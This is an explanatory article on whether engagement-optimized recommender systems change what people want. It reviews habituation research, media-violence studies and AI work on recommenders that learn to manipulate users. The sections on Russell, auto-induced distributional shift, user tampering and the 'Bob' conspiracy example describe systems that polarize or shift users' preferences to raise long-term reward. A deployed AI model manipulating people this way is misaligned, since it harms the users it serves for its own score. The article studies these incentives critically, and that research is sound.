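# Can engagement-optimized content change what people want? Habituation, escalation and preference drift

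## What habituation, escalation and preference change mean

Habituation is the weakening of a person's or animal's response to something they encounter repeatedly. The review *Habituation to pain* dates the first research description of it to 1887, and most experiments since then have used simple stimuli such as tones, lights and food. Habituation is now also a concern on online platforms, many of which choose what each person sees by predicting what that person will click on, watch or reply to. The worry is that people grow used to strong material, look for something stronger, get it, and end up with different tastes.

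Escalation is a move toward stronger or more extreme content over time. Preference drift is a gradual change in a person's preferences that comes from what they see. An escalating feed alone cannot establish preference drift. Suppose a viewer's video feed shows boxing matches and film car chases in January, street fights by June, and footage of real shootings by December, and the viewer watches most of it to the end. The viewer's preferences may have changed, so that they would now pick a street fight over a car chase if both were on the screen. It is also possible that only the feed has changed. More violent clips may have come onto the platform, the software may have detected a taste the viewer already had in January, or the viewer may just watch whatever comes next.

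### Responses that fade and responses that grow

In *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, Davis and Egger describe a cat that turns its head toward a ringing bell, but less often and less far as the ringing is repeated. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn its head as it did at first. A tired neck or a deafened ear would not recover that way, and recordings from the first relay of the auditory system show unchanged electrical activity. The standard definition of habituation therefore excludes fatigue of the senses or muscles, leaving a simple form of learning.

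In 1966 Thompson and Spencer listed nine features by which researchers recognize habituation. *Habituation revisited*, by Rankin and colleagues, later revised the list and added a tenth. The response to a repeated stimulus drops steeply at first and then levels off. It recovers, at least in part, if the stimulus stops for a while. Habituation generalizes only partly to similar stimuli, so a cat that ignores one bell may still turn a little for another. A different stimulus can bring back the response to the original stimulus, which researchers call dishabituation. The tenth feature is that some schedules of repetition have effects that last for hours, days or weeks.

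A feed rarely shows anyone the same clip twice, so any habituation would have to generalize across clips of a similar kind. It may not carry over to other settings, however. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it took place, so a person might grow used to fights on a phone and still react strongly to one in the street.

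Weak stimuli lose their effect fastest during repetition, while very strong ones may keep theirs. But in a 1968 experiment, Davis and Wagner exposed laboratory animals to tones of different intensities, then tested the startle response of all of them with the same tone. The response had changed more in the animals exposed to stronger tones. If video works the same way, brutal clips would stay gripping while someone keeps watching them, but would make milder clips lose more of their effect. A startle reflex in animals is weak evidence for this, so it needs to be tested in people.

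People mostly watch things they enjoy, whereas a bell is more or less neutral. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) argue that rewards habituate too. This conflicts with a basic principle of learning theory, that a reward increases whatever behavior produces it. In their experiments, animals worked to switch on a light, but their effort declined within a single session. Fullness could not explain the decline, because animals do not consume light. Lloyd and colleagues suspect that most everyday rewards, including smiles and praise, also wear off quickly, and that researchers overlooked this because they nearly always used food and water.

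Desensitization is habituation of a negative emotional response, such as distress at the sight of violence. *Desensitized gamers?*, a study of adolescents and violent video games, uses the term in this sense. Therapists desensitize patients on purpose when they treat phobias. Desensitization could affect what people want differently from the fading of a pleasure, which may lead someone to want a bigger thrill. Feeling less distress removes a reason to look away but doesn't by itself give someone a reason to look.

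Satiation is a loss of interest that reverses after a pause. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, defines it more broadly, as a drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption, and counts habituation among its forms. The pause needed for recovery varies widely. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, while people who had listened to the chorus of their favorite song 20 times seemed to have recovered little of their enjoyment three weeks later. People also satiate at different rates, and *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes those whose enjoyment stays flat under repetition from those whose enjoyment declines steadily or drops off fast.

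Repetition can also strengthen a response, which is called sensitization. Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970 that a novel or intense stimulus sets off both habituation and sensitization, and that the visible response is the net result. According to Stahlman (2011), intense or noxious stimuli are likely to cause sensitization first and habituation afterward. Götz and Janik (2011), in *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation*, found that animals avoided startling sounds more after hearing them repeatedly. Similarly, a viewer might react more strongly to the second killing they see than to the first, and less strongly to the twentieth.

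The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more just because it has become familiar. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had people smell a set of odors over several sessions. Ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant odors rose, while ratings of unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment on voting and fictitious news media, cites earlier research in which about ten exposures reliably produced the effect and 30 or more sometimes reversed it. If violent footage works like an unpleasant smell, familiarity alone should not make people like it more.

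### Preference and engagement

A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another when both are on offer. Preferences are comparative, so a viewer can like both car chases and street fights and still prefer one of them. Economists often infer preferences from behavior and call these revealed preferences. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), X counts as at least as good as Y for a person who chose X when Y was also available.

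A choice reveals a preference only among the options that were available. If a feed contains only street fights, watching one doesn't show whether the viewer would rather watch a car chase. Gradual change also makes preferences hard to infer from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old puzzle about a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighboring cups, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Similarly, a feed that gets very slightly rougher every day might never present a contrast that the viewer notices. A year of viewing would then be poor evidence of whether the viewer prefers January's clips to December's.

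A reversal would be better evidence, for example if the viewer is offered a chase and a fight side by side and picks the chase in January but the fight in December. This pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a consistency rule in economics that a person's choices should satisfy if their preferences stay fixed. But Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences can account for addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, with only information, prices and incomes changing. The viewer may, for instance, have learned that the street fights are staged. According to the encyclopedia, such explanations are hard to believe in some cases, such as when a child's favorite activities give way to new pleasures with age.

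A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of the question can sway them. They also define preference more loosely, as any mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. By that definition, a viewer's preferences may have changed even if the viewer has merely stopped flinching at violence. The comparative definition is stricter because it requires that the viewer would now choose differently, and a claim about what people want has to meet this stricter definition.

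Engagement is measurable use of content, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. Inferring people's preferences from this behavior requires all the assumptions above, plus the assumption that people enjoy what they feel driven to seek.

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, and it learns mostly from engagement. In the code that X (2026) released for its For You feed, the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from the rest of the platform that match the user's history, and removes any the user has already seen. A model then uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of 15 reactions to each remaining post, including likes, long looks, blocks and reports. Each post's score is the weighted sum of those probabilities, Σ (weight × P(action)), with positive weights for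 likes and shares and negative weights for blocks and reports. The system ranks the posts by score, then filters out spam, violence and gore, among other things. The user's reactions are added to the history used for the next predictions. The sum has no term for how violent a post is, but more violent posts can still score higher if a particular user likes them more often and looks at them longer. The industry relies less than it once did on ratings, which are closer to stated preferences, because they predict behavior less well, as Franklin and colleagues report.

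### What a claim of drift has to establish

Someone who holds that habituation and a recommender system together changed what the viewer wants is making four claims:

1. The viewer's response to the material weakens with repetition.
2. The viewer then seeks stronger material.
3. The recommender system supplies it.
4. The new preference lasts once the supply stops.

Any of these links can hold while the next one fails. People's response to something can weaken without their looking for anything stronger. When they tire of a favorite song, for example, they usually put on a different one rather than play the old one louder. Redden calls variety a simple remedy for satiation, though often not an ideal one. It can also keep consumption going, as when more variety in a four-course meal led people to eat over 40 percent more. A system built to hold attention could therefore work through variety,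 without making its content more intense.

People can also seek content without getting it. If a viewer on X begins to linger on gory posts and wants more of them, the filter at the end of the ranking process removes such posts, to the extent that it works.

A supply of stronger material need not have a lasting effect. Suppose a horror fan spends October watching increasingly bloody films that a streaming service queues up. By the end of November, the fan may be watching comedies again and may find the milder films they watched in September frightening. Spontaneous recovery, the return of a habituated response after a pause, would produce this result.

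The chain can also start with escalation rather than habituation. Many recommender systems are built on the assumption that users with similar behavior have similar tastes. Such a system might send violent clips to a viewer because similar users watched them, even if that viewer's response had never faded and they had never looked for such clips. If the viewer came to prefer the clips and went on preferring them, that would be drift without habituation.

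### Why media violence is the test case

Screen violence is the natural place to test the chain from habituation to escalation to preference change, because researchers have studied the effects of repeated exposure to it for decades. It also suits experiments because it comes in recognizable grades, most people feel some distress at it initially, and a laboratory can control the dose. Some studies compare people who habitually play violent games with people who do not, while others assign the play and measure responses afterward. According to *Desensitized gamers?*, the brain studies most often have participants passively view pictures. Because these participants make no choices, such studies can test whether the response weakens but provide almost no evidence on whether people seek out more violence.

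This research is still disputed. *Lack of Evidence That Neural Empathic Responses Are Blunted in Excessive Users* describes two rival theories. Under the General Aggression Model, violent games make players more aggressive, at first by cueing aggressive thoughts and over the years through learning and rehearsal. Its supporters also expect desensitization. Under the Catalyst Model, aggression comes mainly from biology, and games affect only the style it takes. Its supporters object that the effects are small and that journals publish mostly positive results. Much of this dispute concerns aggression, which the four links do not involve, since a person could come to prefer violent films without becoming more aggressive. Desensitization is part of the chain, but measurements of it conflict. *Kill the Enemy* cites experiments in which violent games reduced heart and skin responses to violence,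 and others that found no difference between violent and non-violent versions of the same game.

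## The view that optimizing for engagement changes what people want

Some AI researchers argue that recommender systems will change people's preferences because doing so raises the systems' scores. A recommender system is scored on what its users do, and some users click more than others. It can therefore raise its score either by finding content that suits its users or by making them easier to please. On this view, if a viewer's feed moves from boxing matches to real shootings over a year, the viewer's preferences have probably changed too, and the way the system learns helps explain why.

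Most arguments for this view rely on planning, where a system accepts a worse response from users now to get better ones later. These arguments don't involve habituation, which might lead even a system that cannot plan to escalate.

### Making people easier to predict

The best-known version of the argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which the forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes at length, starts from the fact that social media algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they see. Russell argues that the way to do this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they like. His reasoning is that people with extreme political views tend to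 be more predictable in what they click on, so making people more extreme raises click-through.

This assumes that the system uses reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect the largest total reward over time. Such a system can accept fewer clicks today to get more later. Suppose a viewer likes cooking, chess and boxing videos about equally and clicks on a third of what they see. If a few weeks of street-fight videos would lead this viewer to click on nine out of ten of them, a system rewarded for clicks over the whole year would gain from showing them, even if the viewer ignored most of them during those weeks. Making the viewer more predictable is not enough, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but generates no reward.

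Russell makes the same argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and adds that the effect may be contributing to polarization and extremism in many countries. For the manipulation claim, the paper cites only a 2019 *Wired* article that Russell co-wrote. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell extends the worry to any machine meant to satisfy human preferences, since it might gradually mold those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell notes that culture and propaganda already shape people's preferences in ways that benefit those in power.

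According to the forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but current ones probably don't. Changing people is hard, so the gain in predictability would probably be small compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changes in what people prefer from changes in what they know about. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may reliably click on its later videos, but they might have chosen that channel all along if they had known about it.

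### Systems that change their own input

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) put the argument in terms of data. A distributional shift is a change over time in the data that an algorithm receives. If engineers train a crash-prediction system in summer and it is then used on snowy roads, the data have shifted, but the system didn't cause the shift. A shift is auto-induced when the algorithm's own behavior causes it. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions.

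A recommender system can shift the average tastes of its users in two ways. It can change what individual users are interested in, or it can change who its users are, for example by driving away people with moderate tastes. Only the first is preference drift. If a video platform bores its car-chase fans until they leave, the remaining viewers will like violence more on average than the original audience did, although nobody's tastes have changed.

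A system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior would improve its performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if training would not lead the system to that behavior, and revealed if it would. One way to hide the incentive to change users is to make the system myopic, so that it maximizes only the immediate response. Changing users can only improve performance later, so training should not lead a myopic system to do it.

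The researchers tested this with a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic program should still defect, and with the simplest training it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program adjusted itself only to its current reward, but the cooperative ones scored better over several rounds, so population-based training copied them.

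Myopia can also fail without an outer process. In three out of five runs, a program set to ignore the future cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action. The program usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves came just after another cooperative move, when the score was higher whichever move it made. This inflated its estimate of the value of cooperating.

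Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Seeing an article at the top of the page always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate. It also made users' interests change faster and further when the recommender's accuracy was above 60 percent, but reduced the changes when accuracy was lower. The experiment shows that two systems with the same performance measure can change their users by different amounts because they learn differently. It is no evidence that real readers' interests would change, because the researchers built the changes into their simulated users.

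As a remedy, the team rotated programs through different copies of the environment so that no program could benefit from its own earlier moves. This worked well in the game but not in the news service.

### A system that learned to polarize its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies the kind of system Russell describes. The paper calls it user tampering when a system manipulates users' opinions through its recommendations as part of a strategy to maximize long-term engagement.

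Kasirzadeh and Evans start from the premise that the system sees only behavior. Two students might click on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A user's hidden interests therefore affect later clicks. If recommendations also affect those interests, a recommendation can change the system's later reward by changing what the user is interested in. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if the system could raise its reward this way.

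A system may never learn a strategy that it could learn, so they add a stricter test. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. By this test, a feed that changes people's tastes only as a side effect is not tampering.

In their simulation, a Q-learning system gave each user 30 recommendations, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Whenever the system showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75 percent.

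In roughly the first quarter of its recommendations, the system showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which helped it identify their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in its training. It could not polarize centrists, and showed them what they already liked.

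The polarizing strategy gained the system very little. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the time and then stuck with whichever source had done best, collected similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though a mostly harmless one was about as good. But the small gain also supports the forum post's objection. If changing people increases the reward so little in a simulation designed to make it possible, noise on a real platform might hide the gain. The simulated system also used a simple form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best strategy, whereas industrial systems need versions without that guarantee.

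In the simulation, users hardened their views after seeing material they disliked. This backlash is quite different from growing used to violence and wanting more of it.

### The example of Bob

A more general model comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual formal model of decisions over time is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward function, which assigns the rewards, stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues allow it to change, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

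- **S** is the set of possible states of the outside world. The state at step t is s_t.
- **Θ** is the set of possible cognitive states of the person. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- **A** is the set of actions the system can take. The action at step t is a_t.
- **T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)** is the probability that the world and the person will next be in states s_{t+1} and θ_{t+1}, given their present states and the system's action.
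- **R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})** is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to that step. There is one such function for every θ.

The system can influence the person through T, because T allows the person's next cognitive state to depend on what the system does now. Θ covers more than preferences, so a change in θ may mean only that the person has learned something or is in a different mood.

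Since the person may evaluate the same event differently at different times, someone has to decide whose evaluation counts. The real-time reward objective scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step. Over a horizon of H steps, the system maximizes the expected value of

U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are when they click.

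In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He starts in a natural state, in which he dislikes them. Showing him the content puts him in an influenced state, or keeps him there, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The rewards are as follows:

| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
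| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

If the system shows Bob conspiracy content at every step, it loses 100 at the first step, while he still dislikes it, and gains 100 at each later one. Its total over H steps is 100(H − 1) − 100, compared with 10H if it does nothing. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. The totals are 100 and 30 over three steps, and 800 and 100 over ten. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist immediately and keep him that way. Bob in his natural state would have scored ten steps of this content at −1,000.

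Carroll and colleagues chose these numbers because they seemed plausible, and the result depends on them. If the influenced Bob valued conspiracy content at only 10, the system would never recover its initial loss. If he valued it at 20, influencing him would increase the system's total reward only over horizons longer than 12 steps. A theorem in the paper covers a wider class of cases, in which a person can be in one of two cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average long-run reward is higher after the change than it could be without the change, a system with a long enough horizon will have an incentive to cause it.

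The planning argument therefore depends on the empirical premise that people engage more after their preferences change than before. For violent video, this would mean that someone who has come to prefer footage of shootings watches more than they did when they preferred car chases. The payoffs also don't determine whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same payoffs for an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, after which she wants it to keep nudging her.

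A myopic system would not change the natural Bob, because +10 now is better than −100 now. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories.

### Escalation without planning

Myopia doesn't prevent every kind of influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a myopic system shows users clickbait because it gets more engagement than news at first. The clickbait leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations and lowers engagement later, so a system that plans further ahead avoids it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which a myopic system pushed users' preferences toward the same point as a system trained by reinforcement learning did, though less strongly. It also proposes a way to penalize such shifts.

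Habituation could produce escalation in a myopic system too. The following toy model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any data. Every video has an intensity, measured in arbitrary units. The viewer's habituation level, h, is the intensity they are used to, and it starts at a baseline, b. Engagement peaks for content 1 unit above h, because the viewer finds milder videos dull and much stronger ones unpleasant. Each session at this peak raises h by 0.2. Between sessions the viewer partly recovers, which removes a tenth of the excess of h over baseline:

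next h = h + 0.2 − 0.1 × (h − b)

A myopic system picks whatever will get the most engagement in the current session, which is always content at h + 1. Nothing in its calculation concerns what the session will do to h. But because h rises, the content gets stronger anyway:

| Session | h above baseline, with recovery | Content above baseline, with recovery | h above baseline, no recovery | Content above baseline, no recovery |
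|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 51 | 1.99 | 2.99 | 10 | 11 |

The value of h levels off only with recovery, at the point where each session adds as much as recovery removes. This happens when 0.2 = 0.1 × (h − b), so h settles 0.2/0.1 = 2 units above the baseline b, and the content settles 3 units above b.

This escalation doesn't increase engagement. The viewer engages just as much with the content in session 51 as in session 1, so even a system that could plan would gain nothing by raising h. Nor is the escalation user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's strict sense, because at any given h the system would make the same choice if its recommendations had no effect on the viewer. Escalation can therefore happen this way even if stronger tastes aren't more profitable.

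The viewer's preferences change in the model. If offered a choice between videos 1 unit and 3 units above baseline, the viewer would pick the milder one in session 1 and the stronger one in session 51. If the model includes recovery, the change fades once the viewer stops watching. The excess falls by a tenth with each missed session, so less than half of it remains after seven and about a tenth after 22. The new preference would last only if recovery were very slow or absent.

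Escalation depends on the assumption that people prefer content slightly stronger than what they are used to. Suppose h rises by a fifth of the gap between the content's intensity and h, which gives the same 0.2 when the gap is 1 unit. If viewers most enjoyed the intensity they were already used to, there would be no gap and no escalation. If they always preferred the same intensity, say 1 unit above baseline, the system would keep showing them that intensity, and they would get used to it without the feed becoming stronger. Or they might get tired of fights and want a cooking video instead, just as people who tire of a song usually put on a different one.

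### What current feeds maximize

The planning argument applies only to systems that learn from long-run results. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommender systems had traditionally been optimized for short-term results, but that long-term optimization was becoming more common. By then, Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, according to the forum post on Russell's claim.

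Some work on very large platforms now aims directly at retention, meaning that users keep coming back. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a recommender to improve retention and increase the number of daily users. Retention depends on many interactions, so it is hard to tell how much any single video contributed, and a model that predicts responses one video at a time can't optimize it. Cai and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, with the recommender as the agent, the users as its environment and no final step, which is essentially the situation in Russell's argument.

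Interest in long-term engagement has continued. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes most research as aiming either to predict immediate feedback or to improve long-term engagement, and reports that reinforcement learning is already widely used. QCon's *Speaker* page for Gaurav Chakravorty, a Meta engineer who has worked on Facebook video and Instagram, advertises a talk on reinforcement learning for retention, which it calls "the true north star of effective recommendation engines".

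Immediate responses still play a large part in ranking. X's For You feed, for instance, ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions to each post. Long-run goals can enter such a system through the weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) reports that platforms commonly rank by a weighted average of this kind, and treats the choice of weights as a way to maximize an overall goal such as long-term retention or growth.

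Another option is to adjust the scores of an existing system. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, developed a survey measure of how users perceive content, then built a model to stand in for the survey and used the model to adjust scores in the final stage of ranking on a social media platform. In a 14-day experiment, the change improved engagement, retention and content quality. Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues, in a paper on Meta's research site, used reinforcement learning to shift an existing system toward recommendations with higher long-term engagement. Their method improves the existing strategy once instead of searching for the best possible one. In a live test on a system that handles billions of impressions a day, it outperformed the production version on long-term engagement.

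Large platforms have gone well beyond predicting the next click, though often by adding a long-run correction to a system that predicts immediate reactions. It is harder to tell how common this is, because companies tend to publish their new methods, which probably makes long-run training look more widespread in the research literature than it is.

A system that maximizes retention may learn to annoy people less without learning to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A system also cannot learn a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon. If turning a fan of car chases into a fan of street fights takes a year and increases retention only after that, a 14-day experiment will not reward it.

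The planning argument can still hold when the ranking model is myopic. When a company tunes the weights for retention, or keeps whichever version of its feed brings the most users back, it adds an outer process that selects for long-run results. In Krueger and colleagues' game, a process of this kind was enough to make myopic programs act as if they were planning. The effect was stronger with larger populations of programs and more frequent selection, so it may be weak in practice, where a company compares a few versions every couple of weeks. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much real recommender systems manipulate users' preferences, though field experiments, including one on X, now provide evidence on part of the question.

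## The view that algorithms find and sort tastes people already have

A feed may escalate only because the recommender system has found a taste the user already had, which is called preference discovery. Suppose a viewer has always preferred street fights to boxing matches. The system knows nothing about the viewer at first, so it shows boxing, which many people watch. When the viewer lingers on the rougher clips, the system adds more of them until the feed is mostly street fights. In usage data, this can look just like preference drift.

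### Dispositions that come before the feed

How much people like intense material seems to depend partly on personality. The most relevant trait is sensation seeking, which *Disordered eating in adolescence* defines as seeking varied, novel, complex and intense experiences and accepting risks to get them. According to *Genetic, psychosocial, and demographic factors associated with social disinhibition in Mexican-origin youth*, the trait's heritability is 40 to 60 percent, so genetic differences account for about half the variation between people.

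Sensation seeking is only fairly stable, at least in the young. *Stability of and change in substance use risk personality* compared early adolescents' scores on several risk-related traits, including sensation seeking, over 18 months. The correlation between earlier and later scores was about 0.50 for girls and 0.33 for boys, though sensation seeking was one of the more stable traits. It also rises through childhood, peaks at around 19 and then declines. A 15-year-old's feed may therefore become more intense over two years because growing up, rather than the feed, has changed the viewer's preferences.

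Sensation seekers tend to like horror films more, but Martin (2019) found in *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* that the relationship is inconsistent across studies. One study of 121 people at a cinema showing two horror films found no link between the trait and enjoyment. However, people who hate horror rarely buy tickets for it, so a cinema audience is a poor sample for detecting a link. Liking excitement is also different from liking gore. In *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film*, Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024) had 558 people rate horror scenes and found that disgust lowered their enjoyment but not their excitement.

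People also choose media to suit their moods. The same viewer may want to watch a comedy after a bad day and a fight on a dull evening, so a month of violent videos in their feed might only mean that they were bored that month. According to The Journalist's Resource, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson has suggested that users' motives, rather than content, drive their experiences with media.

Ferguson's catalyst model applies similar reasoning to violence. *Violent Video Games and Aggression* (Ferguson, Rueda and colleagues, 2008) proposes that a genetic predisposition leads to an aggressive temperament in childhood and an aggressive personality in adulthood, and that family violence can strengthen this development. Stress, such as a divorce or legal trouble, then supplies the motive for a particular violent act. In this model, media affect only the form of the act. Someone might copy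 an attack from a video game, but they would have been violent in some other way without it. Ferguson and colleagues add that people actively look for models of behavior that fit their disposition, so aggressive people seek out violent games.

If aggressive people seek out violent media, aggression at one time should predict violent viewing later. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, which surveyed Chinese junior high school students three times, gives this mixed support. Aggression in the first survey did not predict exposure to violent media in the second, which is evidence against the idea. But exposure in the first survey predicted aggression in the second, which predicted exposure in the third. Disposition may therefore guide what people watch, but in this study it was partly a result of what they had watched before.

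### An audience waiting for something to watch

The best-known version of the selection argument concerns politics. In the late 2010s, many journalists and some researchers thought that YouTube's recommendations were drawing moderate viewers into the far right. The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips called this the "zombie bite" theory in a draft paper. Horta Ribeiro (2019), a co-author of a competing study, quotes a passage from the draft in which they claimed that the far-right audience already existed and had lacked only media that matched its views.

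Suppose a viewer's ideal political commentary is an 8 on a ten-point scale of extremeness, but television offers nothing above 5. The viewer watches commentary at 5 until somebody starts uploading videos at 8, then switches to those. Viewing records would show a sharp move toward extremism, although the viewer's ideal had been 8 all along.

*Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) explains why right-wing political videos appeared on the platform. One person with a laptop can make an hour of political video in an hour, and can live on donations from fans even if YouTube withholds advertising money. Recommendations then match these videos to the people most likely to want them. To explain the demand, Munger and Phillips point to unemployment and social isolation, which YouTube didn't cause and which research links to sympathy for the far right.

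Munger and Phillips's main evidence is that viewing of far-right videos had been falling since mid-2017, before YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote them. If recommendations had been steadily converting moderates, viewing should have kept growing until the company stepped in. This is suggestive, but total views don't show what happened to any individual, and YouTube could have made other changes earlier. Munger and Phillips acknowledge that it is hard to separate why people watched the videos from how the videos affected them, a problem that later audits and experiments have tackled more directly. They also claim less than they did in the draft, saying only that the audience *could* have existed already.

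Munger has since moved further from the idea of a fixed audience. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) argues that creators adapt their videos to likes, views and comments, and that audiences and creators radicalize each other. On this account, tastes do change, even if the algorithm isn't designed to change them.

### Users who push back

Users can also ignore a feed they dislike, or leave it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user whose opinion, x, lies between −1 and 1. The user starts at x₀ and the feed keeps recommending content at u. After a click, the user's next opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinion, the current one and the content:

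next x = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

If the user doesn't click, the content has no effect and the opinion moves back toward x₀. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, a user who starts at −1 and is always recommended content at 1 ends up at 0, halfway to the feed's position, if they click on everything. If they gradually stop clicking, they return to −1.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), adds the influence of friends. In its model, users click less often whenever they have drifted too far from their original opinion. If the feed and the friends stay far enough from that opinion, the probability of clicking falls to zero. Pushing users would then lose the platform clicks, which weakens the planning argument that platforms benefit from changing users.

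Neither paper uses data on real users. The return to x₀ follows from an assumption that something always pulls people back to their original opinion. The model also assumes that users know how far their opinions have moved, which they may not if the feed changes gradually.

### Why a bored viewer might want a change

A viewer who is bored with car chases may want something different rather than something more violent. Even sensation seekers want variety and novelty as well as intensity. *Longitudinal Associations between Sensation Seeking and Its Components and Alcohol Use* lists susceptibility to boredom, including an intolerance of repetition, among the trait's components.

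Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, work out what a recommender should do with viewers who get bored and recover. A bandit is a decision problem in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and collects a reward. In a rebounding bandit, each option has its own satiation level, s, which starts at zero, rises after the system picks the option and falls while the option rests. Leaving out random noise, the rules are:

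next s = γ(s + 1) if the system picks the option, or γs if it doesn't

reward = b − λs

b is the reward for a fresh option, γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next session, and λ is how much satiation lowers the reward. The table uses γ = 0.5 and λ = 8. In the top two rows, car chases and cooking videos are equally good when fresh, with b = 80. In the bottom two, the viewer prefers chases, which have b = 87.

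| What the system shows | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal appeal: chases every time | 80 | 76 | 74 | 73 | 303 |
| Equal appeal: chases and cooking in turn | 80 | 80 | 78 | 78 | 316 |
| Chases preferred: chases every time | 87 | 83 | 81 | 80 | 331 |
| Chases preferred: cooking in session 3 only | 87 | 83 | 80 | 84 | 334 |

Liu and colleagues prove that when all options have the same b, γ and λ, the best policy is to cycle through them. A myopic system does this without planning, because the option shown least recently always gives the highest immediate reward. When the options differ, planning can help. In the bottom row, the system shows cooking in session 3, where a myopic system would have shown chases. This gives up 1 point in session 3 but gains 4 in session 4, because the viewer has partly recovered from the chases.

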